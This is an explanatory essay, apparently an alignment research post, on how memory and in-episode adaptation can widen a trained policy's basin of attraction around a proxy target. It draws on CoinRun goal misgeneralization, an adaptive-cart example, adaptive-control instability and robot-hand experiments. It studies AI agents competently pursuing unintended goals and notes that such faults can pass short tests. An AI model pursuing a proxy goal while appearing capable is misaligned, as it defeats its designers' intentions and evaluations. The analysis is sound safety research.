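# How adaptation can widen the basin of attraction around a proxy target

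## What are the target and the basin of attraction of a trained policy?

Reinforcement learning uses trial and error to train a computer program to act. The program, or agent, observes its environment, takes an action, observes the result, and repeats this until the episode (one run of the task from start to finish) ends. During training, its designers assign a number, the reward, to what happens, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program to favour the actions that brought more reward. The result is a policy, a rule that turns what the agent has observed into its next action. The policy is usually a neural network, and its weights, the numbers that training adjusted, stay fixed once training ends.

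The effect of an action depends on the environment's dynamics, the rule that determines the next state from the current state and the action. For a walking robot, the dynamics include the friction of the floor and whether one of its joints is broken. The policy and the environment act on each other in turn, and engineers call the two together a closed loop. A thermostat and the room it heats form a closed loop. The room's temperature would drift with the weather without the thermostat, but with it the temperature settles at twenty degrees and returns there after someone opens a window for a minute.

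Write *s* for the state of the environment, φ for the quantities that fix its dynamics, and π for a policy that acts on the present state alone. One step of the closed loop is then

*s*′ = *f*(*s*, π(*s*), φ).

With π and φ fixed, this is a rule that maps each state to the next. We can ask where applying the rule repeatedly tends to lead, and how far away a starting state can be and still lead there. We can ask this of any trained policy, whether or not it is the one its designers hoped for.

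### Flint's definition of an optimizing system

Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, calls something an optimizing system if it tends to move towards a small set of configurations from anywhere in a larger set, even when disturbed along the way. A configuration is a complete description of the system at one moment. The small set is the target set and the larger one is the basin of attraction. The definition does not require identifying a part of the system that does the optimizing. A tree qualifies because it grows towards full size from a seed or a stump, though no single part of it is the optimizer. Billiard balls in motion do not qualify, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest.

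Flint's first example is a short program that computes the square root of two. It starts with an estimate *x* = 1 and moves it in small steps downhill on the function (*x*² − 2)², whose lowest points lie where *x*² = 2. If someone interrupts the program with a debugger and changes *x* to 5, the program moves downhill from 5 and still arrives at 1.41421356. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer if a central variable were overwritten while it was running.

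The target set here has one member, the configuration with √2 in the variable. Flint takes the basin to be every number the variable can hold, but the basin is smaller than that. In Flint's code, each step replaces *x* with *x* − 0.004*x*(*x*² − 2). If the stranger writes in 0, the slope is zero and the program halts with the wrong answer. If the stranger writes in −3, the estimate goes to −√2. Any ordinary positive value up to about 15.8 leads back to √2, but above about 22.4 each step overshoots by more than the one before and the estimate diverges. The printed answer doesn't show where the basin's edges are, so one has to calculate them or find them by disturbing the program.

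Another of Flint's examples is a ball in a valley. The target is the ball at the bottom, and the basin is every place in the valley where one might put it down. If the ball is knocked sideways as it rolls, it still ends at the bottom, but a barrier across the slope stops it. A robot whose goal is to have the ball at the bottom lifts it over the barrier, and a capable enough robot would deal with many other obstacles that gravity alone cannot. Flint calls the system with the robot more robust because it reaches the same target despite more kinds of disturbance.

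Flint keeps the basin as the same set of ball positions and treats the barrier as a perturbation. The barrier could equally be treated as part of the configuration. Then "ball halfway up, barrier below it" is outside the basin of the bare valley but inside the basin of the valley with the robot, so the robot has widened the basin. Both descriptions give the same facts about the ball, but the second is more convenient for trained policies because many of the disturbances that matter for them are changes in the dynamics.

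The robot also adds new weaknesses. A microscopic change is unlikely to ruin a rolling ball, but changing one bit in the robot's computer may disable the robot. It may also flip a sign in the robot's code, so that the robot works just as hard to move the ball to the highest point.

From examples like these Flint draws three measures:

- Robustness is the number of dimensions along which one can disturb the system without changing where it tends, and the size of the disturbance it can absorb along each.
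- Duality is the extent to which one can separate a part that does the optimizing from a part that undergoes it. Robot and ball come apart cleanly, while a tree does not come apart at all.
- Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can give the system a new target set and leave it an optimizing system, as the flipped sign does.

A trained policy in its environment is strongly dual, since the network sits in a computer, separate from the things it moves. Its robustness is therefore likely to be uneven. It may keep working after large changes to the world but fail after small changes to its own weights. Retargetability matters when a policy has the wrong target and someone wants to change the target while keeping the skill.

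### Attractors, and whether perturbations need a mention

Most of this was already in dynamical systems theory, the mathematical study of rules that carry a state forward in time, as Flint acknowledges. In that theory, an attractor is a set towards which many starting states tend. In a review of the essay, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy called the clause about perturbations redundant. If the system is still in the basin after a perturbation, it goes to the target, because that is what being in the basin means. Kosoy also objected that the definition leaves out learning, which bears on what memory adds.

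This holds as long as every disturbance changes the state and not the rule. Meyer (2015), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Resilience in Ecology*, separates disturbances of the state from changes in the parameters, the quantities that shape the rule, and illustrates the difference with d*x*/d*t* = μ + *x* − *x*³. When the parameter μ is zero, the system has stable resting points at −1 and 1, and every negative starting value leads to −1. As μ rises, the left basin shrinks. Once μ passes about 0.385, the left resting point no longer exists, and a system that had settled there moves to the one on the right, even though no disturbance pushed *x* out of its basin.

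Meyer also shows that Kosoy's argument holds again if we treat μ as one more coordinate of the state, one that never changes by itself. The basin is then a region in the plane of *x* and μ, and a change in μ is a disturbance like any other. So the clause is redundant once the configuration lists everything that anyone might disturb. In practice it is easy to leave something out, as the ball and the barrier show, and including the clause at least means specifying which disturbances one has in mind.

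Meyer notes that the size of a basin is the right thing to measure for a single push, but that under repeated pushes it also matters how strongly the system recovers between them. Several small pushes may together carry the state out of the basin, even if none could do so alone. This can happen even in a wide basin if the pull back toward the target is weak.

*Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology* (Proverbio, Katz and Giordano, 2025) connects robustness with uncertain or varying parameters, and resilience with noise and shocks from outside. Flint's "robustness" covers both kinds of disturbance, which is the useful sense here.

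For a trained policy, a configuration can therefore include the state of the environment, the parameters φ of its dynamics, and the contents of the agent's memory. The basin of a target set is the set of configurations from which the closed loop reaches the target before the episode ends, or does so with at least some stated probability if chance plays a part. Flint also suggests a time limit, but on the grounds that every physical system eventually runs down. Widening the basin means adding configurations to it. For example, a policy that still reaches its target after the floor turns slippery has a wider basin than one that falls over.

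### The agent that ran past the coin

A policy's target need not be the one its designers intended. In goal misgeneralization, a policy trained with a correct reward competently pursues an unintended goal in situations that training did not cover. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places that the character could reach, the agents ran to the end of the level as capably as before and generally ignored the coin.

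Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and also tested the agent with the coin made invisible. The average reward hardly changed, which suggests that the agent had collected coins only by chance. The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained were somewhat more sensitive to the coin, and missed it less often than a policy that ignored it would have.

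In the training levels, an agent would behave in much the same way whether it was heading right, to the wall, or to where the coin usually is. Langosco and colleagues separated these possible targets by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which uses this experiment to explain goal misgeneralization, describes the agent as navigating to the coin's original location. That is close, but the wall test suggests the target was more a direction than a place. The agent's critic, a second network that estimates future reward and guides the policy's training, gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, so inferring the target from the critic would have given the wrong answer.

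The CoinRun agent is still good at something, unlike an agent that simply cannot cope. Shah and colleagues give a clear example of the latter. When they inverted the view of an agent that navigates a three-dimensional world, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent.

Langosco and colleagues turn that difference into a formal definition. They consider a trajectory τ, the record of what happened in an episode, and two ways of explaining it. One is that it came from an agent pursuing some reward function *R*. The other is that it came from a "device", a fixed rule *d* from observations to actions with no goal behind it. Each explanation averages over its candidates, weighted by how likely each was beforehand (the η terms):

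*p*_agt(τ) = Σ_*R* *p*(τ | *R*) η(*R*)

*p*_dev(τ) = Σ_*d* *p*(τ | *d*) η(*d*)

A policy goal-misgeneralizes if it earns low reward in the new environment and *p*_agt(τ) is greater than *p*_dev(τ) on average over its trajectories there.

The researchers tested the definition on a 20-by-20 grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 of being an agent to a walker that always took the shortest path to the old goal square, wherever the goal now was, and 0.07 to a walker that wandered at random unless it came across the one path it knew. The definition therefore classified both cases correctly. But the researchers scripted the walkers to imitate the two failures, so the test checks the definition and provides little evidence about trained networks. They also concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

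Shah and colleagues give a definition that doesn't use the probabilities and applies to any learning system. They call a model capable of a task if it needs only a little tuning to do the task well, compared with learning it from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does well at that goal without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the new setting, the model has the capabilities that the intended goal needs, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. Neither definition requires the network to represent a goal explicitly.

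The two definitions differ on an agent that runs expertly to the end of the level, past a coin on a high ledge, and could not easily learn the jump needed to reach it. Langosco and colleagues would count this as goal misgeneralization, since the agent is goal-directed and its reward is low. Shah and colleagues would call it a failure of capability, because the agent could not easily learn the jump. Their extra condition seems useful for deciding whether a wrong target is to blame, since this agent would have missed the coin even with the right target.

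Neither definition is precise about how badly the policy has to perform. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that Langosco and colleagues define goal-directedness formally but not low reward, and that Shah and colleagues don't set a reference value either. This hardly matters in CoinRun, where an agent that misses the coin gets no reward, but it matters much more for measuring how much harm a wrong target does.

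### CoinRun in terms of targets and basins

In CoinRun, a configuration includes the layout of the level and the positions of the character, the enemies and the coin. The intended target set contains the configurations in which the character touches the coin. The policy instead pursues a proxy target set, which contains the configurations in which the character is as far right as the level allows. During training, a policy that reached either set also reached the other.

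*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines this overlap exactly, calling a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. A policy that pursues the proxy optimally on such a level also earns the highest possible true reward, so training on that level never favors another policy over it. The training levels in CoinRun were all non-distinguishing, or close to it, so the reward, though correct, did not favor pursuing the coin over pursuing the right-hand end of the level.

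Moving the coin perturbs the configuration. The new configuration is still in the basin of the proxy target, so the closed loop takes the character to the same place as before, where there is no longer a coin. In a failure of competence, the perturbation instead moves the configuration outside the basins of both targets, and the character gets stuck or dies. The same policy can fail in either way, depending on what is disturbed and by how much.

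What the experimenters call the agent's capability is, on this description, largely the width of the proxy's basin. They trained on many varied levels so that the agent would cope with levels it had never seen, and it did. But because the coin was always at the end, all that variety widened the basin around the wrong target. (Levels with the coin elsewhere would have been variety of another sort.)

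The redescription does not explain why training produced a policy that targets the proxy when targeting the coin would have worked as well. It also does not uniquely identify the proxy target, since telling two candidates apart took a special wall. And the evidence for a wide basin in CoinRun comes from new layouts with the same dynamics, since Langosco and colleagues did not change how high the character jumps or how fast it falls.

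The agent had no memory and chose each action from the current screen alone, so if three jumps in a row had fallen short, it could not have noticed and adjusted the fourth. An agent with memory might have done so. When a policy has learned a proxy target in training, memory and adaptation during the episode may let the closed loop reach that proxy from more states and under dynamics that training never included. Unless the adaptation also moves the target, the policy's pursuit of the wrong target then becomes more robust, along with its skill.

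## How does memory enlarge the basin?

A policy with memory chooses each action from what happened earlier in the episode as well as from what it observes now. Write *x* for the state of the environment, θ for the quantities that fix its dynamics (these were *s* and φ in the earlier formula), and *m* for the contents of the memory. One step of the closed loop now has two parts:

*x*′ = *f*(*x*, *u*, θ), where *u* = π(*x*, *m*)

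*m*′ = *g*(*m*, *x*, *u*, *x*′)

After the environment moves, the memory updates with information about the transition. The policy never observes θ directly, but *x*′ depends on θ and *m*′ depends on *x*′, so information about the dynamics can enter the memory and affect the next action. Training has already fixed both π and *g*.

### Measuring a basin

A configuration is now the triple (*x*, *m*, θ). The basin *B* of a target set *P* contains every configuration from which, with probability at least 1 − δ, the closed loop enters *P* by a deadline *T* and stays there until the episode ends. Measuring the basin's size requires choosing a probability distribution ν over configurations, which specifies how likely each perturbation is. The size is ν(*B*), the probability that a configuration drawn from ν lies in *B*.

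Dynamical systems theory already has this quantity. Schultz, Menck and colleagues (2016), in *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation*, call it basin stability and define it without a deadline. Morr, Kuehn and Datseris (2025), in *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems*, also give a version with a deadline, because a system that recovers very slowly may as well not have recovered. The deadline can matter a lot. In a simple model of the Atlantic's circulation, they increased the flow of fresh water until the strong current was no longer a stable state. The starting points that had led to it now led to the weak current, but so slowly that many missed the deadline.

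The number of configurations in the basin and their volume both depend on how someone chose to describe the system, so neither is a good measure of the basin, although either would be simpler to use. A commenter on Flint's essay pointed out that dummy variables can be added to any system's description, with the dynamics resetting them to zero at every step. The target set stays the same size while the basin grows with each new variable, so any system can be made to look like an arbitrarily powerful optimizer. A program that only sets a variable to zero is equally unimpressive whether the variable has 8 bits or 64, but it takes 256 configurations to one in the first case and about 18 billion billion to one in the second.

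The objection is especially hard to answer for memory because memory is itself an extra dimension. Giving the CoinRun agent a memory that it never used would multiply the number of configurations from which it reaches the wall by the number of possible memory states, without changing its behavior.

Measuring the basin by probability avoids this inflation. If the loop reaches *P* whatever the dummy variables contain, adding them does not change the basin's size, because their possible values have a total probability of one. But someone has to choose the distribution ν, and that choice can determine the result. A distribution concentrated on mild disturbances gives nearly every policy a basin of size one. So anyone claiming that memory widened a basin needs to state ν and use the same distribution of *x* and θ for the policies with and without memory. They should also start the memory from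 its ordinary initial contents, *m*₀, and test tampering with the memory separately.

For most trained policies nobody can work out the basin by algebra, but one can estimate its size by drawing *N* configurations from ν, running the loop from each (several times, if chance plays a part), and taking the fraction that succeed. If the true size is *S*, the standard error is √(*S*(1 − *S*)/*N*), and Schultz and colleagues point out that the number of dimensions does not appear in this formula. A thousand draws measure a basin of size one third to within about 1.5 percentage points. Rare outcomes need more draws, about 100,000 to measure a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure to within a tenth of its value. The method can also break down when the basins of different targets interleave at every scale. For one such system, Schultz and colleagues' estimates varied by up to 50 percent with the number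 of digits the computer kept.

### Steering a class of universes

Kosoy objects that Flint's definition leaves out learning. On Kosoy's view, agency is optimization plus learning, so an agent can steer any of a class of universes towards an outcome without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Kosoy includes learning for a practical reason: if optimization alone were the source of the danger, the study of AI risk would also have to cover pandemics and runaway global warming, which call for different remedies.

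Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, argues similarly, from philosophy, that agency presupposes control and that control comes from learning. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page on the foundations of agency, uses a looser criterion that counts simple attractors as optimizers, though it treats agents as the more interesting class.

Putting θ into the configuration answers part of the complaint. Each value of θ is a different universe in Kosoy's sense. If the basin contains many values of θ, all paired with the same initial memory *m*₀, then the loop steers many universes to the same target from the same starting knowledge. *Minimax dual control with finite-dimensional information state* (Kjellqvist, 2024) treats a system's unknown governing matrices as added coordinates, as Meyer did with μ, except that the controller cannot observe them. This turns the class of possible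 systems into one larger system with a hidden part.

A basin can be wide in θ without any learning. For example, a ball rolls to the bottom of its valley on the Moon as well as on Earth. If learning is responsible for the width, the contents of the memory should come to depend on θ, and the basin should shrink if we remove that dependence, for instance by resetting the memory to *m*₀ at every step. Kosoy is therefore right that the definition of a basin alone does not single out agents, but it does give us a quantity we can measure with learning on and with it off.

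### An example with an unknown gain

Suppose a cart stands on a straight track at position *x*, and a controller pushes it by an amount *u* at each step:

*x*′ = *x* + *b*·*u*

The gain *b* is how far the cart moves for each unit of push, and it is negative if the motor is wired backwards. The controller does not know *b*, which plays the role of θ. The designers wanted the cart to stop at a marker, but the marker was at 10 in every training episode, and the policy has learned to go to 10, the proxy target.

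In training *b* was always 1, so a memoryless rule was good enough:

*u* = −(*x* − 10)

The cart's error is its distance from the target, *e* = *x* − 10. Substituting the rule into the dynamics gives *e*′ = (1 − *b*)*e*, so a gain of *b* = 1 brings the cart to the target in one step. The error shrinks only if 1 − *b* is between −1 and 1, so *b* must be between 0 and 2. If ν makes every gain from −3 to 3 equally likely, the basin has size one third.

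A gentler rule, *u* = −*k*(*x* − 10), does better. It shrinks the error when *kb* is between 0 and 2, so *k* = 0.5 works for every positive gain in the range and widens the basin to one half. No *k* can widen it further, because a *k* that works for positive gains sends the cart the wrong way when the gain is negative.

Now give the controller a memory that holds one number, *b̂*, its estimate of the gain. The estimate starts at 1. After each step the controller divides the distance the cart moved by the push, and it uses the result to choose the next push:

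*b̂* = (*x*′ − *x*)/*u*

*u* = −(*x* − 10)/*b̂*

If the push was zero, it keeps the old estimate. Suppose the true gain is −0.5 and the cart starts at 0. The first push is 10, as under the fixed rule, and the cart moves backwards to −5, so the estimate becomes −5/10 = −0.5. The next push is 15/(−0.5) = −30, which moves the cart forward by 15, to the target at 10. Under the fixed rule, the cart goes from 0 to −5, then −12.5, then −23.75, and its distance from the target grows by half at each step.

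Without noise, the adaptive rule reaches 10 within two steps for every nonzero gain. It also recovers from later changes. Suppose the cart is resting at 10 when someone shoves it to 4 and rewires the motor so that *b* = 2. The old estimate of −0.5 produces a push of −12, which sends the cart to −20. The rule then updates its estimate to 2, and the next push of 15 returns the cart to 10.

For a fairer comparison, one can add a deadline of five steps and a limit of 20 on the size of any push, and count the cart as having arrived if it is within 0.1 of the target. With the cart starting at 0 and gains again uniform from −3 to 3, the basin of the proxy target has these sizes:

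| Rule | No deadline or limit | Five steps, pushes up to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, *k* = 1 | 33% | 13% |
| Best fixed *k* | 50% | 28% |
| Adaptive | 100% | 96% |

These figures depend on ν. If the motor were made precisely enough that *b* was always between 0.7 and 1.3, the original fixed rule would also score 100 percent in five steps, so memory would not improve the score. Every rule in the table would score zero on the same test if *b* were always between −0.1 and 0.1.

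Resetting *b̂* to 1 at every step turns the adaptive rule back into the fixed one, and the basin shrinks back to a third, so the rule passes the test for learning. A wide basin alone would not have shown this, because a rule that does not use the evidence can also have one. For example, a rule could alternate between pushing with *k* = 0.4 on one step and *k* = −0.4 on the next. Over two steps it multiplies the error by (1 − 0.4*b*)(1 + 0.4*b*) = 1 − 0.16*b*², which lies between −1 and 1 for every gain in the range except zero. The cart eventually reaches the target whichever way the motor is wired, even though the controller stores only whether the step is odd or even. (Kjellqvist gives a similar alternating rule for a system whose controller measures how far the state is from zero but not on which side.) However, the alternating rule is very slow. With *b* = −0.5 it removes 4 percent of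 the error every two steps and needs more than 200 steps to come within 0.1 of the target, while the adaptive rule needs two.

The estimate of *b* uses the cart's positions and the push but not the marker's position, so it cannot show whether 10 was the right target. If the marker now stands at 4, the cart still goes to 10, and does so from nearly three times as many gains as it would without memory. The basin of the intended target is empty with or without memory. The same adaptive rule would have been just as good at reaching 4 if training had set the target to 4 instead of 10.

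### Where the wider basin ends

The four percent of gains that the adaptive rule cannot handle in five steps lie between about −0.14 and 0.11. For these gains, the estimate is exact after one step, but the actuator is too weak for this to help, since a push of 20 barely moves the cart.

The gap is narrow, but it lies in the middle of the range. A cart running normally at *b* = 0.15 is within 0.04 of a gain from which the loop would fail the test. Morr and colleagues therefore list a separate measure, the minimal critical shock, which is the size of the smallest disturbance that prevents the system from returning to the attractor. They also measure how far a system moves away before it comes back. With *b* = −3, the adaptive rule sends the cart from 0 to −30 before bringing it to 10. If the track ended at −20, the cart would fall off while the controller was still adjusting to the direction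 in which the motor was wired.

According to *Bounding the first exit from the basin* (2017), one can multiply the probabilities of recovering from repeated shocks only if the shocks are far enough apart for the system to settle in between. Under that condition, a loop that recovers from 96 percent of shocks has about a 44 percent chance of surviving twenty. If the loop has memory, the memory must settle too, because an estimate left over from one shock affects the response to the next.

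Noise causes more trouble than any of this. If a random amount ε is added to each movement of the cart, the estimate becomes *b* + ε/*u*, which can be far from *b* when the push *u* is small. Suppose *b* = −0.5, the estimate is correct, and the cart is at 10.1. The controller pushes by 0.2, which should move the cart back by 0.1, but a random nudge of 0.099 the other way leaves it at 10.099. The cart has moved −0.001 for a push of 0.2, so the estimate becomes −0.005, a hundred times too small. The next push is 19.8, which sends the cart back to 0.2, almost where it began. The cart then returns, because such a large push gives a good estimate, but it has not stayed at the target. *Adaptive Control* (Åström, 2020), a lecture that uses the same system with noise and a target of zero, says of a related rule, "Very bad to divide by *b̂*!"

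The usual remedy is to combine all the evidence so far, giving more weight to the larger pushes. The memory then holds two numbers, the estimate *b̂* and its variance *P*. If the noise has variance σ², Åström gives the update as

*b̂*′ = *b̂* + *K*(*x*′ − *x* − *b̂u*), where *K* = *uP*/(σ² + *u*²*P*)

*P*′ = σ²*P*/(σ² + *u*²*P*)

When the push is zero, *K* is zero and the estimate doesn't change. With σ = 0.1 and *P* = 1, a push of 10 reduces the variance to 0.0001, while a push of 0.01 reduces it only to 0.99. The controller therefore learns most about the motor when the cart is far from the target, and almost nothing once the cart has arrived.

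This is harmless while *b* is constant. If *b* can change, the controller also has to discount old evidence, and it gets no new evidence while the cart rests at the target. For a related problem, Kjellqvist describes a controller in which the sign of the gain is "learned, forgotten, and relearned online".

A cautious controller minimizes the expected squared error one step ahead by using the rule *u* = −*b̂*(*x* − 10)/(*b̂*² + *P*). It pushes less when the estimate is uncertain. With *b̂* = 0.5 and *P* = 1, it pushes a fifth as hard as the rule that divides by *b̂*. But weaker pushes produce less evidence, so the uncertainty grows and the pushes get weaker still. Ritschel (2025), in *Stochastic Adaptive Control*, calls this "turn-off" and considers cautious controllers generally unsuitable for systems whose parameters vary over time.

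The best rule over many steps has to balance moving the cart against learning about the motor, a problem that the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum named dual control in 1960. Åström and Helmersson computed the best rule for this system in *Dual Control of an Integrator with Unknown Gain* (1986). The rule has no simple formula, but all it needs from the past is the pair (*b̂*, *P*), so a very small memory is enough for the best possible adaptation here.

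Relying on more of the past protects the loop against noise but also exposes it to errors in what it has stored. Suppose the true gain is −0.5 and someone overwrites the memory with *b̂* = 0.5 and *P* = 0, a wrong estimate with no uncertainty. If the controller divides by *b̂*, every push has the wrong sign and the error doubles at each step. Since *P* = 0 makes *K* zero, new evidence can't correct the estimate. The fixed rule, which has no memory to corrupt, would diverge more slowly. The simpler adaptive rule, which uses only the last step, would recover from the same tampering after one bad push.

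### Adaptive controllers that became unstable

Engineers have built controllers that estimate and adjust as they run since the 1950s, at first mostly for aircraft. Åström calls those early years the brave era, when people would hack a system together, simulate it and fly it. In November 1967 an X-15 rocket plane with an adaptive autopilot crashed. According to Åström, this happened because its gain-adjustment logic did not raise the gain fast enough.

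By about 1980, researchers had proved that several adaptive controllers were stable, but the proofs made strong assumptions about the plant, which is the system being controlled. One proof that Åström cites assumes that the sign of the gain is known in advance. The proofs also assumed an upper limit on the complexity of the plant's dynamics. Real plants break that assumption because every physical system has fast vibrations or lags that the designer's model leaves out.

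*Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) examined adaptive controllers designed without accounting for some of the controlled system's fast dynamics. These controllers adjust each parameter by multiplying the output error by another signal in the loop and adding up the product over time. A small sinusoidal disturbance in the measured output appears in both signals, and the product of two waves of the same frequency generally does not average out to zero. If one is sin ω*t* and the other is *a* sin ω*t*, their product averages *a*/2, so the running total grows like *at*/2 for as long as the disturbance lasts. The parameter therefore drifts even though the controlled system has not changed. Eventually it reaches a value at which the neglected fast dynamics make the loop unstable.

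They confirmed this in simulation, using a simple plant with a pair of fast, well-damped modes that the controller's design ignored. The command was a constant 2.0, and the disturbance was a sine wave of amplitude 0.5. The output appeared to settle into a steady ripple while one parameter kept drifting, and then the loop went unstable. A constant disturbance had the same effect, but it had to be larger to act as quickly. A smaller disturbance only delays the failure. The time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output, so a tenth of the disturbance takes a hundred times as long. Rohrs's doctoral thesis, *Adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, extends the analysis to controllers that act in discrete steps, including "dead-beat" ones, which, like the rule for the cart, aim to remove the error in as few steps as possible.

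Adaptation here removes configurations from the basin as well as adding them. Rohrs and colleagues note that when a linear controller has fixed parameters, disturbances do not affect whether the loop is stable. A fixed controller that suited the plant would have stayed stable under the hum indefinitely. The adaptive controller can handle plants that the fixed one cannot, but it becomes unstable on this one if a small disturbance lasts long enough. Whether adaptation enlarges the basin overall therefore depends on how much weight ν gives to unfamiliar plants relative to persistent disturbances.

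When Rohrs and colleagues (1985) published the result in a journal, the editor noted that it had already stirred up discussion for years, and the journal printed a commentary by Åström after the paper. The paper's conclusion that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence was too pessimistic about adaptive control as a whole. Åström reports that one adaptive controller raised an ore crusher's output by 15 percent and another cut a ship's fuel consumption by 3 percent. Later designs also deal with the drift directly. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, prove robustness to unmodelled dynamics for linear plants whose full state is measurable, using a method that keeps the adaptive parameter within set bounds.

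A trained policy with memory may not contain anything like the running total that caused the drift, so the result does not predict that such a policy will fail this way. But the policy usually has no stability proof, and its designers may not know what its memory holds. In Rohrs and colleagues' simulations, the output looked settled long before the loop failed, so a policy with a similar fault could pass every test whose episodes were too short for the drift to matter.

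## What have experiments shown about recovery under changed dynamics?

The cart used a hand-written adaptive rule that estimated a single number, but a trained policy has to learn how to estimate the dynamics. Most of the evidence on whether policies do this comes from robotics, where engineers train a policy in simulation and then run it on a machine whose friction, masses and delays differ from the simulator's. In the experiments below, the policies pursued the targets their designers intended, so the results concern the width of the basin and don't show what happens when the target is wrong.

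### Pushing a puck with and without memory

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained a robot arm to push a puck to a chosen spot on a table. They used dynamics randomization, which means they drew new values for the simulator's 95 physical parameters in each episode. These included the mass of each link of the arm, the friction under the puck and the delay between actions. The reward depended only on whether the puck was close enough to the spot.

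The main policy contained an LSTM, a recurrent network whose hidden state carries a summary of the episode from one step to the next. The LSTM received the state of the arm and puck and the previous action. The goal went to a separate branch without memory because it carries no information about the dynamics. The memory could therefore help the policy infer how the puck moves, but it held no information about where the puck should go.

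They compared this policy with three others, in simulation and on a real arm that none of the policies had trained on:

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 91% | 89% (28 trials) |
| Last 8 states and actions as input | 87% | 70% (20 trials) |
| No memory | 83% | 67% (12 trials) |
| No memory, no randomization | 51% | 0% (10 trials) |

The recurrent policy did best, but there were so few trials that its lead over the memoryless policy on the real arm was only about one and a half standard errors. The effect of randomization is much clearer. When Peng and colleagues trained the LSTM with a fixed delay between actions, its success rate on the real arm fell to 29 percent. When they trained it without simulated sensor noise, the rate fell to 25 percent. Both versions did much worse than the memoryless policy trained with full randomization,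 which succeeded 67 percent of the time.

In another test, a packet of chips taped under the puck changed how it slid. The recurrent policy still succeeded 91 percent of the time. No other policy was tested this way, so we don't know how much of that robustness came from its memory.

### The robot hand and the Rubik's cube

At OpenAI, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, trained a five-fingered robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube. A standard solver worked out the sequence of moves. The policy, which again had an LSTM, received each move as a goal and carried it out by either rotating the top face or flipping the cube to bring another face to the top. It trained entirely in simulation, on roughly 13,000 years of experience.

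Choosing ranges for the simulator's parameters by hand is laborious, so the researchers introduced automatic domain randomization, which sets the ranges during training. Each parameter starts at a single value, so at first there is only one environment. From time to time the algorithm fixes one parameter at one end of its current range, draws the others at random, and records how many goals the policy achieves. Once it has enough results for that end of the range, it averages them. If the average is above an upper threshold, it moves that end outwards by a fixed step, and if the average is below a lower threshold, it moves the end inwards. The training distribution over the dynamics θ therefore spreads towards the edge of the policy's current basin, and spreads further as the policy improves. The researchers measure its variety by an entropy, which for *d* parameters with ranges from φ*ᵢ*ᴸ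 to φ*ᵢ*ᴴ is the average logarithm of their widths:

*H* = (1/*d*) Σ*ᵢ* log(φ*ᵢ*ᴴ − φ*ᵢ*ᴸ)

Policies trained with more variety did better on the real robot hand. On the simpler task of turning a block to a series of orientations, the mean number of successes in a row (out of a possible 50) rose with the entropy of the training conditions, from 1.4 to 3.2, 13.3, 16.0 and finally 32.0. A policy trained on hand-picked ranges averaged only 2.7, although it trained for as long as the policy that averaged 13.3. On the Rubik's cube, the best policy averaged 26.8 successful moves. Solving a full scramble takes 43 moves, which the hand completed in two of ten trials. All these policies had memory, so the comparison measures the effect of training variety rather than memory.

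To test what the memory contributed, the researchers ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand only had to flip the cube, up to 50 times. They intervened after the 10th flip and again after the 30th. In some runs they wiped the hidden state, in others they redrew the physical parameters without changing the memory or the cube's position, and in others they disabled a random joint.

Without any intervention, the policy needed about 5.6 seconds for the first flip and eventually settled at about 4 seconds. It was also much more likely to fail in the early flips. The timings include only trials that reached 50 flips. Otherwise the harder environments would have dropped out, and the average time would have fallen even for a policy that never adapted. But the timings therefore leave out every disturbance the policy failed to survive, so the failure rates are better evidence about the basin.

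After a memory wipe, the time per flip jumped and then came down. The jump was smaller than the initial delay, probably because the cube was already well placed in the hand, and the failure rate stayed close to zero. Redrawing the dynamics affected the time similarly but caused more failures than the wipe. The researchers suggest that the policy was still acting as the old dynamics required, much as the cart's controller does when its stored estimate of the gain is out of date.

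Disabling a joint partway through a trial caused a large jump in failures, which then declined over the following flips. Recovery was only partial, because the policy never quite did as well as in trials where the joint had been disabled from the start. In those trials, it never did as well as with an intact hand. The researchers suggest that the policy may have recovered less fully from a mid-trial change because its memory had become fixed on what it had learned about the intact hand, or because it had less time to learn about the broken one.

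The wipe shows that the contents of the memory made the hand faster. It gives less support to the claim that they widened the basin, since the hand still flipped the cube without them but took longer. With a tight enough deadline, those slower flips would count as failures, and the memory would then widen the basin. Part of the delay may also be unrelated to learning the dynamics, because the policy's inputs included positions but no velocities, so a wipe also removed its information about how fast the cube was moving. However, a few observations would restore that information, and they came every 0.08 seconds, so its loss cannot explain an improvement that continued over several flips.

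On the real hand, the researchers noticed that the policy seemed more likely to drop the cube early in a trial and after it had been stuck on a difficult face rotation for a while. They suspect that in the second case the policy's memory had lost its information about flipping, because the cube had barely moved for several seconds. They did not measure this effect. The cart has the same problem when it rests at its target and receives no new evidence about the gain.

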